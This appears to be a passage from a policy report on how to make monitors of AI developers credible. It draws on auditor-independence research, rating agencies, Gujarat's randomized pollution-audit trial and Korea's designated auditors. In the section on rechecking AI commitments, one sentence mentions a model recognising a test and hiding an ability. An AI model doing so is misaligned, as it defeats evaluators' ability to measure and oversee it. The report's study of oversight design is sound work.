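METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it benefits from access, which gives its researchers material that nobody else can study and probably helps it attract staff and donors. The same condition applies if f stands for the yearly value of that access. If access is worth $1 million a year to an evaluator, the evaluator must have at least $45 million at risk for honesty to be in its financial interest. At $2 million a year, the threshold is $90 million.

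An evaluator that depends on donors has a lot to lose if it is caught in a cover-up, because donors who pay for independent evaluation would have little reason to keep giving. If being caught cost METR $71 million, the amount it recently raised, METR would be better off reporting honestly in the first example but not in the second. Refusing fees therefore helps but doesn't guarantee honest reporting.

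Selfless evaluators who believe that outside scrutiny prevents disasters may also be tempted to soften one finding so that they can make more important ones later. Donor funding doesn't reduce this motive, and could even attract people who feel it strongly.

A company can also withdraw access gradually, by answering questions slowly or giving the next interesting dataset to another evaluator, without an embarrassing public break. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes two related problems: auditors may feel pressure not to insist on sufficient access, and well-resourced companies can choose which auditors get privileged information. A right to stay in the building would not solve either problem unless it came with a right to see specified records.

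### How much a clean report should reassure

A reader of a clean report wants to know how likely it is that the developer broke a commitment anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. If v is the chance of a violation before the report, r is the share of violations that the monitor reports, and the monitor never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean report is

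v(1 − r) / [v(1 − r) + (1 − v)]

Suppose 20 of 100 developers have broken a commitment. A monitor that reports 80% of violations exposes 16 of them. It gives clean reports to the other 4 and to the 80 developers that kept their commitments, so 4 of its 84 clean reports (4.8%) are wrong. A monitor that reports only 30% of violations exposes 6 developers and clears 14 violators, so 14 of its 94 clean reports (14.9%) are wrong. A clean report from the second monitor therefore lowers the probability that a developer broke a commitment only from 20% to 14.9%.

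Simunic and Stein use a similar formula for financial audits. They justify leaving out false alarms by assuming that an auditor who finds signs of a serious error keeps checking until it knows whether the error is real. The assumption is plausible for account books, which an auditor can recheck against receipts and bank records, but less so for a dispute over whether a developer took "adequate time" to make a model safe.

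Readers rarely know r, the share of violations a monitor reports, and this is unfair to honest retained monitors. Suppose a reader thinks a monitor is equally likely to report 80% of violations or 30%. After a clean report, the reader would put the chance of a violation at 10.1%. If the monitor does report 80%, the correct figure is 4.8%, but the reader can't tell. An honest monitor therefore benefits from terms that protect it from the developer, even if it would have written the same report without them.

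### Detection times disclosure

In 1981, DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. The share of breaches reported is therefore the share discovered multiplied by the share of discovered breaches that are reported.

A monitor hired by the developer could detect more violations but disclose a smaller share of them. Suppose a retained monitor with good access detects 80% of violations and discloses half of those, while an appointed monitor whom the company resents and keeps at a distance detects 40% and discloses 95% of those.

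| Monitor | Detects | Discloses | Reports overall | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained, good access | 80% | 50% | 40% | 13.0% |
| Appointed, poor access | 40% | 95% | 38% | 13.4% |
| Appointed, good access | 80% | 95% | 76% | 5.7% |

The retained monitor sees twice as much as the appointed monitor with poor access, but the two are almost equally credible. In this example, a neutral body would gain nothing by appointing monitors without securing them access. Good access would double the share of violations that the appointed monitor reports.

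In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) model audits of AI agents by multiplying the chance that an auditor catches a fault by the chance that the auditor reports it. They count only faults that leave evidence the auditor can examine. They assume, without measuring, that the chance of reporting is 60% for an internal team, 90% for an outside firm that the company pays, and 100% for an auditor that has enforceable access and is appointed and paid by a third party.

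In the example, the system being audited is an AI agent that checks a company's invoices. With independent AI tools and tamper-proof records, the outside firm finds and reports 77.3% of faults of the hardest kinds, and an appointed auditor with the same tools reports 85.9%. But if the appointed auditor has only ordinary logs, which the company can rewrite, it misses every fault in two of the four categories. An outside firm that uses an AI model from the same family as the agent's reports only 8.9%, because both models tend to miss the same things.

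On these numbers, evidence and tools matter more than who hires the auditor. But the benefit of independent appointment is modest because of the assumption that a firm hired by the company discloses 90% of what it finds. If the firm disclosed half, its 77.3% would fall to about 43%, and independent appointment would double it. Studies of real auditors and inspectors are needed to determine how much less they disclose when the company hires them.

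### Bias that the monitor does not notice

All of these calculations treat a misleading report as a deliberate choice. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that auditors are usually biased while weighing the evidence, so they believe the favourable reports they sign. If so, raising L would do little, because an auditor who thinks a report is true doesn't expect anyone to expose it as misleading.

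Their main evidence came from experiments on a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants took the side of the plaintiff or the defendant, read identical case materials and privately predicted what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than defendants. Neither paying people for accurate predictions nor having them write an essay for the other side made a measurable difference. After the researchers explained the bias, participants expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The bias shrank substantially only when people read the materials before learning which side they were on.

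Auditors know who the client is before they open the files, and several features of auditing add to the pressure to favor that client. They know the managers whom an unfavorable report would hurt, but not the strangers who would be harmed by a false one. An unfavorable report would anger the client immediately, whereas a lawsuit over a false one would come much later, if at all. Standards are also often vague enough to justify the answer the client wants. Six evaluators who share an office with Anthropic's staff and assess whether a risk is "very low" would face all of these pressures.

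In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that an outside investor had hired them to examine the same accounts. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

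The effect is modest, but the auditors were under little pressure, since there was no real client, no money changed hands, and nobody had to defend an opinion. They also had reasons to be careful, because they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". On the other hand, nobody risked a lawsuit for a wrong answer. The investor condition is the closest in the study to neutral appointment, since an investor, like a regulator, mainly wants to know the truth.

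Two further experiments separated the effect of money from the effect of loyalty. In the first, 112 members of the public, in groups of four, played the roles of a company's buyer, its seller and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

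Moore and colleagues compared advisers who earned a fixed fee, advisers who earned more if their client did well, and advisers who hoped for future business from the client. They found no significant difference between the three groups' private estimates, but the hope of future business affected what advisers told their clients. Only 17% of the advisers hoping for future business endorsed the client's figure as it stood, compared with about half of the others, and two-thirds of the changes that group suggested moved the figure further in the client's favour.

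The last experiment paid all advisers a fixed fee and varied how well they knew their clients. Advisers who never met the client were somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance.

These results suggest that working on a company's behalf can bias a monitor, even without a financial reason. This matters for METR, whose main safeguard is that it takes no fee. But the comparison is loose, because the advisers' job was to help one side get a good price, while METR's is to find problems. The study also had fewer than ten advisers for each combination of role and pay, too few to rule out that money matters as well.

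*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes a process of "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An evaluator's sincere statement that it feels no pressure is therefore weak evidence that it is unbiased.

However, unconscious bias is not inevitable. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, King (2000) set out to challenge the claim that auditors can't be independent. He paired 44 students playing managers with 44 playing auditors. The managers decided how much of an investor's money to steal, and the auditors' guesses of that amount determined how thorough their audits would be. When managers could send friendly messages and behave well in the early rounds, auditors trusted them too much and managers stole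 more.

King then had some of the auditors meet each other first and told them he would reveal to the group which of them owed the most in damages. Their excess trust disappeared, although the financial incentives were the same. The study was small, with eleven pairs in each condition, but it suggests a remedy that doesn't require a neutral body. Evaluators could review one another's work and publish who had missed what. This would work best if their professional circle didn't include AI company staff, but METR's does.

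### Reputation and liability

Many economists doubt that auditors will readily misreport for a client, because an auditor's business depends mostly on its reputation. DeAngelo argues that an auditor's other clients act as a "collateral bond", because an auditor who lies for one client risks losing all the rest. Large firms with many clients should therefore be the most independent. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of American auditors, found that they reported more conservatively on larger clients and attributed this to the protection of reputation.

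Suppose one monitor worked for all six companies that signed the White House accord, at $5 million a year each. Lying for one would put the other five contracts at risk. At $45 million each, they are worth $225 million, exactly the loss needed to make honesty more profitable than lying in the first calculation. But the monitor would still earn about 17% of its fees from each company. Other industries often treat 10% or 15% from one client as a threat to independence, and Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit because it has so few large companies.

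The bond also works only if the other five companies would drop a monitor caught being lenient. Companies pay for a credible auditor out of self-interest when others penalise them for having a weak one. Simunic and Stein explain that a bank may charge more for a loan, or refuse it, if it doesn't trust the borrower's accounts, and investors may offer less for the shares. AI developers would need similar pressure from investors, customers or governments, because without it a monitor could gain clients by being known as lenient.

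Liability could discourage auditors from favoring the client, since investors who lose money can sue them. A member of the public who relied on a clean AI safety report would have more trouble showing a financial loss, at least until the model did serious damage. Even for financial auditors, Moore and colleagues doubt that the threat of lawsuits balances the pressure to please the client, because the client's displeasure is much more immediate and certain.

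Credit rating agencies show how reputation can fail. They rate how likely a bond is to default, and the sellers of the bonds pay them. Many investments with top ratings collapsed in 2007 and 2008. In April 2007, an analyst at one agency wrote in an email that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes the email and models the incentives.

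In the model, an agency privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad and proposes a rating. The seller pays only if it decides to publish that rating. If the agency calls a bad investment good, investors find out only if the investment defaults, and they ignore the agency's ratings from then on. The agency inflates its rating whenever the fee exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the future profits it would lose.

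Bolton and colleagues show that rating agencies are most likely to inflate ratings in a boom. More investors then take ratings at face value, which makes a good rating worth more to the seller, and fewer investments default, so agencies are less likely to be exposed. Agencies also have more reason to inflate ratings for large or repeat customers. AI monitoring fits this pattern well because it has a few very large clients and many customers who can't judge a report for themselves. If a developer skips a promised safety test and no accident follows, its monitor avoids the exposure an accident would have brought.

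The model may even overstate how much reputation keeps agencies honest. It assumes that after a default, investors can tell for certain whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, an assumption its authors call somewhat extreme. A monitor that failed to report a broken commitment could usually say, truthfully or not, that it never saw the evidence.

Competition between rating agencies doesn't necessarily help. With two agencies, a seller can collect two ratings and publish only the better one, so investors can end up worse informed than with a single agency. Training more AI evaluators, which the field badly needs, could have a similar effect if developers could commission several reports and publish only the most favorable. Bolton and colleagues consider making sellers pay before they see the rating, which removes the reason to inflate it, and disclosing every rating an agency produces,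 which stops sellers from shopping for the best one. They add that an agency that has already been paid may work less carefully, so somebody would have to check its methods.

### What an appointed monitor stands to gain

An appointed monitor has to please the neutral body that can remove it, instead of the developer. In the repeat-business condition, p becomes the chance that this body drops a monitor whose report it dislikes. A government may dislike an adverse report if it wants its own AI companies to win, or a clean report if it is feuding with the company. Fixed terms and a rule against dismissal without cause would protect appointed monitors as well as retained ones.

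Budgets also affect what an appointed monitor can find. A legislature can weaken a monitor by underfunding it, without interfering in any report. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their second level of assurance would cost $1 million or more per audit. At that level, auditors check the company's claims against direct evidence but could still miss a secret training run. If a neutral body could afford only this level for each developer, its monitors would be unable to verify a promise to slow down, even if they were honest.

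The way a neutral body pays its monitors can bias their reports in the opposite direction from a fee paid by the developer. If a monitor's appointment lasts until the developer is fully compliant, a clean report would end fees worth $45 million in the earlier example, so the monitor has a reason to keep finding small faults. A fixed fee for the whole job removes that motive but rewards the monitor for finishing quickly.

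A monitor's staff may also hope to work for the developer one day, whoever appoints the monitor. AI companies pay far more than a public body is likely to. A long cooling-off period would reduce the conflict, but could leave too few qualified people to do the work. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently worked at an AI company could do narrow technical tasks in an audit led by someone else.

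Appointed monitors may also raise too many alarms. If a monitor misses a violation and a disaster follows, the public will blame the monitor. If it raises a needless alarm, the developer bears most of the harm, perhaps through a delayed release. A cautious monitor will therefore report anything doubtful. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that an auditor who flagged everything would get a perfect score for detection. They would require reports to give the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate wherever someone has measured them.

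False alarms make both accusations and clean reports less informative. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 developers have broken a commitment. If the monitor reports 80% of violations but also accuses 30% of the developers that kept their commitments, it makes 16 correct accusations and 24 false ones, so only 40% of its accusations are right. The chance of a violation after a clean report rises from 4.8% without false alarms to 6.7%.

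A monitor hired by the company is less likely to publish errors that make the company look bad, because the company will dispute them. An appointed monitor's work could be checked in the same way. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company correct factual errors in a draft at set points in the audit, and keeping its objections on record so that readers can see how the auditor answered them.

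## What happened when auditors were assigned at random and paid from a common fund?

In 2009 and 2010, four economists worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India, to test how much auditors hold back for the companies that hire them. In the experiment, 233 industrial plants got auditors who were assigned at random and paid from a common fund, while another 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors under the new rules filed 80% fewer false reports of compliance, and that the plants they audited polluted less.

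### The old system

In 1995, farmers sued the government of the Indian state of Gujarat for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering plants with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a charity that helped to fund the experiment. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

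The court had foreseen conflicts of interest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could disqualify it for filing inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure. Judging by the published terms, no monitor of an AI developer works under rules this strict.

Despite the safeguards, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported, because plants paid too little for the work. Proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review.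 Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Within each region, the economists chose about half the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
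- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Each auditor's readings had a 20% chance of a backcheck. Staff from an engineering college returned unannounced, typically ten days later, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

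The colleges had little reason to please the plants, because the audit rules let them audit only a different class of plant. Near the end of the second year, the economists also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there did not know that anyone might recheck their work, and the regulator never received the colleges' results. The economists could then compare the auditor's reading with the college's reading of the same chimney or drain in both groups.

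### What the backchecks found

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in boiler smoke. In the backchecks, 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. If plants had been aiming for just under the limit, the backcheck readings would have clustered there too. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, probably because it cost an auditor less to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure a low one.

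Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Random assignment and the other changes cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. These results also allow a rough estimate of the share of violations that auditors report. Readers of an AI monitor's work can only guess at that share. The table assumes that auditors never reported a violation where the backcheck found none.

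| | Auditor hired by the plant | Auditor under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, by backcheck | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, by auditor | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance of a violation after a clean reading | 34% | 8% |

A clean reading from a hired auditor lowered the chance of a violation only from 44% to 34%. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Its auditors reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with only 14% in the backchecks.

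About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution again and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, the research centre behind the study, describes this as a 28% cut. Most of the cut was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

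The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

A second experiment raised government inspections from two to four a year at many of the same plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports preliminary results. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The economists attribute the small effect to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

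### The same audit firms in both groups

Audit firms volunteered for the new system, but a difference in honesty between those that joined and those that didn't can't explain the result. Some firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so the economists could compare reports from the same firm. A firm's reports on plants it had been assigned were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pollutant within the limit than its reports on plants that had hired it. The gap between the two groups as a whole was 15 points. The higher fee can't explain the result by itself either, because extra income would have given a firm more resources for all its audits.

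This comparison has two weaknesses. When the economists measured each firm against the backchecks, the gap was in the same direction, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. A firm with several teams might also have sent its most careful one to the plants where it expected a backcheck.

Still, the result is a reason not to judge AI monitors by reputation alone, because the same organisation may report differently under different terms. METR has worked under several sets of terms at two companies, but its reports don't allow a similar comparison because it answered different questions each time and nobody repeated its measurements.

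The experiment reveals less about unconscious bias, because an auditor who writes down a reading without taking it knows that it is invented.

### Which of the four changes worked?

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Their 80% is the combined effect of random assignment, central payment, higher fees, backchecks and accuracy bonuses. A government that appointed AI developers' monitors but made none of the other changes should not expect the same result.

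The economists argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If nobody checked the work, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money without doing a better audit. If plants still chose their auditors, backchecks would have to outweigh the business that a reputation for leniency brings in. Random assignment also achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. In the repeat-business condition, random assignment lowers the chance of losing the client, and backchecks raise the chance of exposure.

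Accuracy bonuses began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling as they cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. Duflo and colleagues infer that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but acknowledge that this comparison was not randomised. They also reassigned auditors at the start of that year, so new auditors could account for some of the jump.

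The experiment also produced weaker evidence that backchecks improve accuracy on their own. When a college had recently rechecked an auditor's work at a plant under the old system, the auditor's later reports on plants under that system became more accurate, presumably because the auditor now expected more checks. If so, backchecks could improve monitoring by retained monitors as well as appointed ones.

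In 2011 Italy tried something closer to random assignment alone. It stopped letting mayors choose the auditors of their towns' accounts and began drawing them by lot. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. The improvement was greatest where auditors had been most at risk of serving the mayor's interests. The study measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits.

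### What Gujarat kept

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions and leave out some of the plants' costs.

The researchers recommended that Gujarat keep the random assignment, fixed fees and backchecks. The regulator's leaders agreed in 2012, but the High Court had to approve the change, which took until January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors so that officials can't influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL. As of 2019, the backchecks had still not begun. Officials reviewed the audit reports themselves and gave 3ie no reason for the delay. 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

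Random assignment and fixed fees may not be enough without backchecks. In 2022, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national audit office, reviewed reports from the reformed system on 26 industrial units. According to its *Other important issues*, the auditors' air readings did not match those from the regulator's own inspections. The CAG did not give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they could reflect careless sampling as easily as favouritism. Its sample also included refineries and power stations, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants.

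Other states showed interest in the model. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) issued a circular under which it would select auditors at random and pay them itself from a fixed charge on each plant. Andhra Pradesh also studied the model. Two years after the circular, 3ie found that neither state had changed its system. No one appears to have repeated the full experiment.

India is still setting up a national version. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules for private environmental auditors that call for random assignment, but another clause allows auditors to take assignments from the companies behind the projects. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules ban financial ties between auditors and industry but do not address conflicts arising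 from who pays for the audit. The government put the National Productivity Council in charge in March 2026, and by late May the council had not yet opened applications for auditors.

### Which AI commitments could someone check twice?

The Gujarat reform would probably have a smaller effect on AI audits, because many of Gujarat's hired auditors skipped the measurements, while METR and Apollo do substantial work. Gujarat's old system is still a relevant comparison, since AI developers choose their monitors. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called that system a straw man and complained that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that auditors do better when the audited firm doesn't choose and pay them.

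Backchecking could be more useful than the 80% figure, but it requires something a second person can measure. Developers' commitments vary widely in how measurable they are.

| Commitment | What a second monitor could do | Would this expose a false report? |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Rerun the tests on a saved copy of the model | Usually |
| Protect a released model with safeguards | Attack the public version without warning | Usually |
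| Sweep offices for surveillance devices | Sweep again and inspect the dated records | Partly, since a device could have arrived later |
| Have an internal team check controls on models | Repeat a sample of the team's checks | Partly, if the records are reliable |
| Take adequate time to make a model safe | Review the schedule | No, because "adequate" has no agreed length |
| Keep the risk of sabotage very low | Review the same evidence | No, because honest reviewers can disagree |

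A saved copy of a model is in one way easier to recheck than a chimney, because the copy doesn't change between visits. The second tester would need the same settings and tools as the first, and would have to repeat the test enough times to account for random variation.

Rerunning a test can't correct a flaw in the test itself. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their plants more cleanly that day, so the backchecks were unannounced. A model that recognises a test and hides an ability may do so again on the second run. The second monitor would need to vary the test as well as repeat it.

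Promises about pace would be easier to recheck if they were stated as a quantity. If Amodei's proposed speed limits capped the computing power used in a training run, two monitors could calculate that amount separately and compare answers. Both would need records the company couldn't rewrite, and neither could count a run the company had hidden.

Carbon credits illustrate the trouble with unclear standards. Companies that sell credits for reducing emissions hire the auditors who confirm the reductions. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) reports that a University of Pennsylvania Law School paper found more than 100 judgments by auditors in a single audit. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) adds that such ambiguity makes auditors' bias towards their clients especially strong.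 A backcheck of an AI risk report would have the same problem, because a second reviewer's disagreement would not show that the first was wrong.

The small number of AI developers is another obstacle. If each of the six companies in the White House accord had a 20% chance of a backcheck each year, about one year in four would have none. A neutral body could instead recheck part of every audit. If an auditor misreported five of an audit's 50 checkable claims, a second monitor who picked ten claims at random would have a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five.

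Random assignment is also harder when there are only a few specialists. A lottery could send biosecurity experts to study whether a model deceives its developers. In Italy, Vannutelli found larger improvements where the auditors had more expertise, so a lottery that ignored skill could offset some of the benefit of independence. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when it takes time to understand a client, as it surely does with an AI developer.

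AI audits would also need someone to do the backchecks. Gujarat had engineering colleges that knew how to take the samples and weren't seeking work from the plants. AI has no obvious equivalent because evaluators are scarce, and each additional team would further expose the company's secrets.

Even accurate reports may not change what developers do. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plant owners had reason to fear an honest audit. But a developer caught breaking the White House accord would be accountable only to its customers, its investors and the public.

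## Do auditors, rating agencies and inspectors report more when someone else hires them?

The Gujarat trial changed the selection, payment and checking of auditors together. Other markets have changed them more or less separately, which gives some idea of how much each one matters. South Korea's financial regulator picks the auditor for some companies. The United States began inspecting auditors but still lets clients hire them. Standard & Poor's, a credit rating agency, switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers. Western brands make some suppliers pay for their own factory inspections, and garages in New York compete to test cars.

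Nobody made these changes at random, and in most cases nobody rechecked the monitor's work, so researchers had to infer leniency from indirect signs. Most results point in the same direction as Gujarat's. The main exception is Korea, where the arrangement comes closest to neutral appointment and researchers disagree about whether it worked.

### South Korea's designated auditors

Until 1984, the Korean accountants' institute assigned every company its auditor. Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, write that people thought the audits were poor because auditors had no incentive to improve. Companies could then choose their own auditors, and critics blamed poor audits on unrestrained competition for clients. In 1991 the regulator began choosing auditors for some companies, a practice called designation.

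The regulator designated auditors for companies whose managers seemed most likely to pressure their auditors. A company could be selected for changing auditors for unacceptable reasons, doing badly in a review of its accounts or, until the rules changed, carrying far more debt than its industry's average. It then had to switch to the designated auditor. The regulator ranked audit firms mainly by size and companies by assets, then matched them in order. Companies could hardly predict which firm they would get. The regulator reviewed each case every year and usually released the company after one or two years.

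Researchers can't see how many errors an auditor let through, so they look for signs that managers have manipulated profits, usually discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of a year's profit that has not arrived as cash, such as sales on credit. If a company reports a profit of $100 million but only $70 million of it arrived as cash, its accruals are $30 million. If a statistical model predicts accruals of $20 million for a company of that kind, the other $10 million is discretionary, and a strict auditor would presumably have allowed less of it.

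Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found significantly lower discretionary accruals at companies with designated auditors than at companies that chose their own. They also found lower accruals at companies with designated auditors than at companies that had changed auditors voluntarily. Both groups in this second comparison had new auditors, so having a new auditor can't explain the difference between them.

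Bae and colleagues reproduced Kim and Yi's main result, then showed that it depended on the comparison group. Kim and Yi had compared designated companies with companies that had never had a designated auditor. When Bae and colleagues added the years when the designated companies chose their own auditors to the comparison, the improvement disappeared. They concluded that Kim and Yi had probably measured a difference between two kinds of company rather than the effect of designation.

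The other measures, from 1993 to 2008, were no more encouraging. Under designation, companies had larger discretionary accruals (counting both upward and downward adjustments) and auditors worked fewer hours, which both suggest worse auditing. Auditors were not statistically significantly more likely to attach reservations to their opinions. Companies more often reported small losses, as they would if auditors had stopped managers from turning small losses into small profits, but the number reporting small profits did not clearly fall.

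### Troubled companies and short appointments

The companies that had to accept a designated auditor were already riskier than the rest, which makes either result hard to interpret. Bae and colleagues argue that this should have made designation look more effective, because an independent auditor has the most to correct where managers have the strongest motive to cheat. On this view, finding no improvement even among these companies counts against designation.

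But a company in trouble tends to have unusual accounts whoever audits it. The regulator designated auditors during a company's bad years, so comparing those years with calmer ones could make the designated auditors look worse than they were. The accruals measure also treats a large write-down as a sign of poor auditing, when a strict auditor may have insisted on it. A neutral body that appointed monitors only to AI developers already under suspicion would find it just as hard to tell whether its appointments worked.

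Designation was also brief, so auditors may still have wanted to please the client. In the year after release from designation, 47% of companies replaced the designated auditor, compared with a normal rate of about 15%. Just over half kept it, so an auditor could hope to turn a one-year appointment into a lasting contract.

Bae and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking at designations that lasted more than three years, after which the regulator had to appoint a different auditor. An auditor who expected to stay for the full three years had no future contract to protect. The results were similar, but the auditors had no guarantee at the start that the designation would last that long.

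This selection is less of a problem among companies going public, which all had to accept a designated auditor whether or not the regulator suspected them of anything. *The Effect Of Changes In The Audit Systems On Earnings Management* compared 83 such companies with three control groups and found that the 83 had smaller accruals and profits that matched cash more closely. But the sample is small, and companies about to sell shares for the first time are unusual in other ways.

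Investors seem to have believed that designation worked. *Assigned Auditors and Market Valuation* covered more than 4,000 company-years from 1994 to 2002 and found that investors responded more favourably to reported profits when the regulator had assigned the auditor. They reacted no differently to losses, which makes sense because companies rarely have reason to exaggerate a loss. If Bae and colleagues are right, investors credited designated auditors with an improvement that had not happened. Appointment by a neutral body could also make an AI monitor appear more independent without making it more accurate.

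### Designation for every company in turn

Korea later extended designation well beyond companies under suspicion. After a 2015 accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, a new law took effect in November 2018. Under its periodic designation system, a company chooses its own auditor for six years and must then accept the regulator's choice for three, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*. Because companies enter on this schedule, the designated group should no longer consist mainly of troubled ones. The three-year term is also longer than most earlier designations.

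The studies of this system are more favourable. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, measured how much managers shifted profits between years to hide ups and downs, and found that periodic designation was associated with better reporting. The Korean-language study *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* compared changes at designated companies with changes at others over the same period and found that audit quality improved significantly. The gain was larger where the company had more skilled staff running its internal accounting controls. An outsider may find more when a company's staff can produce good records, which would apply to AI developers too.

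Neither result shows that independence caused the improvement, because audits also became longer and much more expensive. Asia Business Daily reported that the average fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021. Higher fees can pay for more thorough audits regardless of who chooses the auditor.

The increase in fees is also a drawback of not letting clients choose their auditor. A company that can't go elsewhere has little power to bargain over the price. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reported that this complaint grew as designation spread to half of all listed companies. Gujarat avoided this by fixing the fee. By June 2026, fees for Korea's listed companies were falling, and Asia Business Daily's *Falling Audit Fees for Listed Companies* reported that the regulator had promised zero tolerance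 for any decline in quality.

Korean companies also dispute that lower accruals mean better audits. They argued in Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* that a designated auditor might refuse any accounting treatment except the most common one, which would lower accruals even if the rejected treatment had been correct. The companies have an interest in making this argument, but it is reasonable. An appointed monitor that didn't understand an AI developer's safety methods could likewise reject anything unfamiliar and look strict.

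Forcing a company to change auditors also loses the old auditor's knowledge of its business. The Korean evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Bae and colleagues found fewer audit hours under the original system, even though a new auditor should need extra hours to learn the business. Kim and Yi's comparison with voluntary changes suggests that designated auditors did at least as well as other new auditors, but it doesn't show what either group would have found with more experience of the client. The loss would probably be greater in AI, where a replacement could take months to catch up. A cycle of six years of free choice and three of designation would also be slow for an industry in which most of the companies' safety promises are less than four years old.

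### Inspecting auditors whom clients still hire

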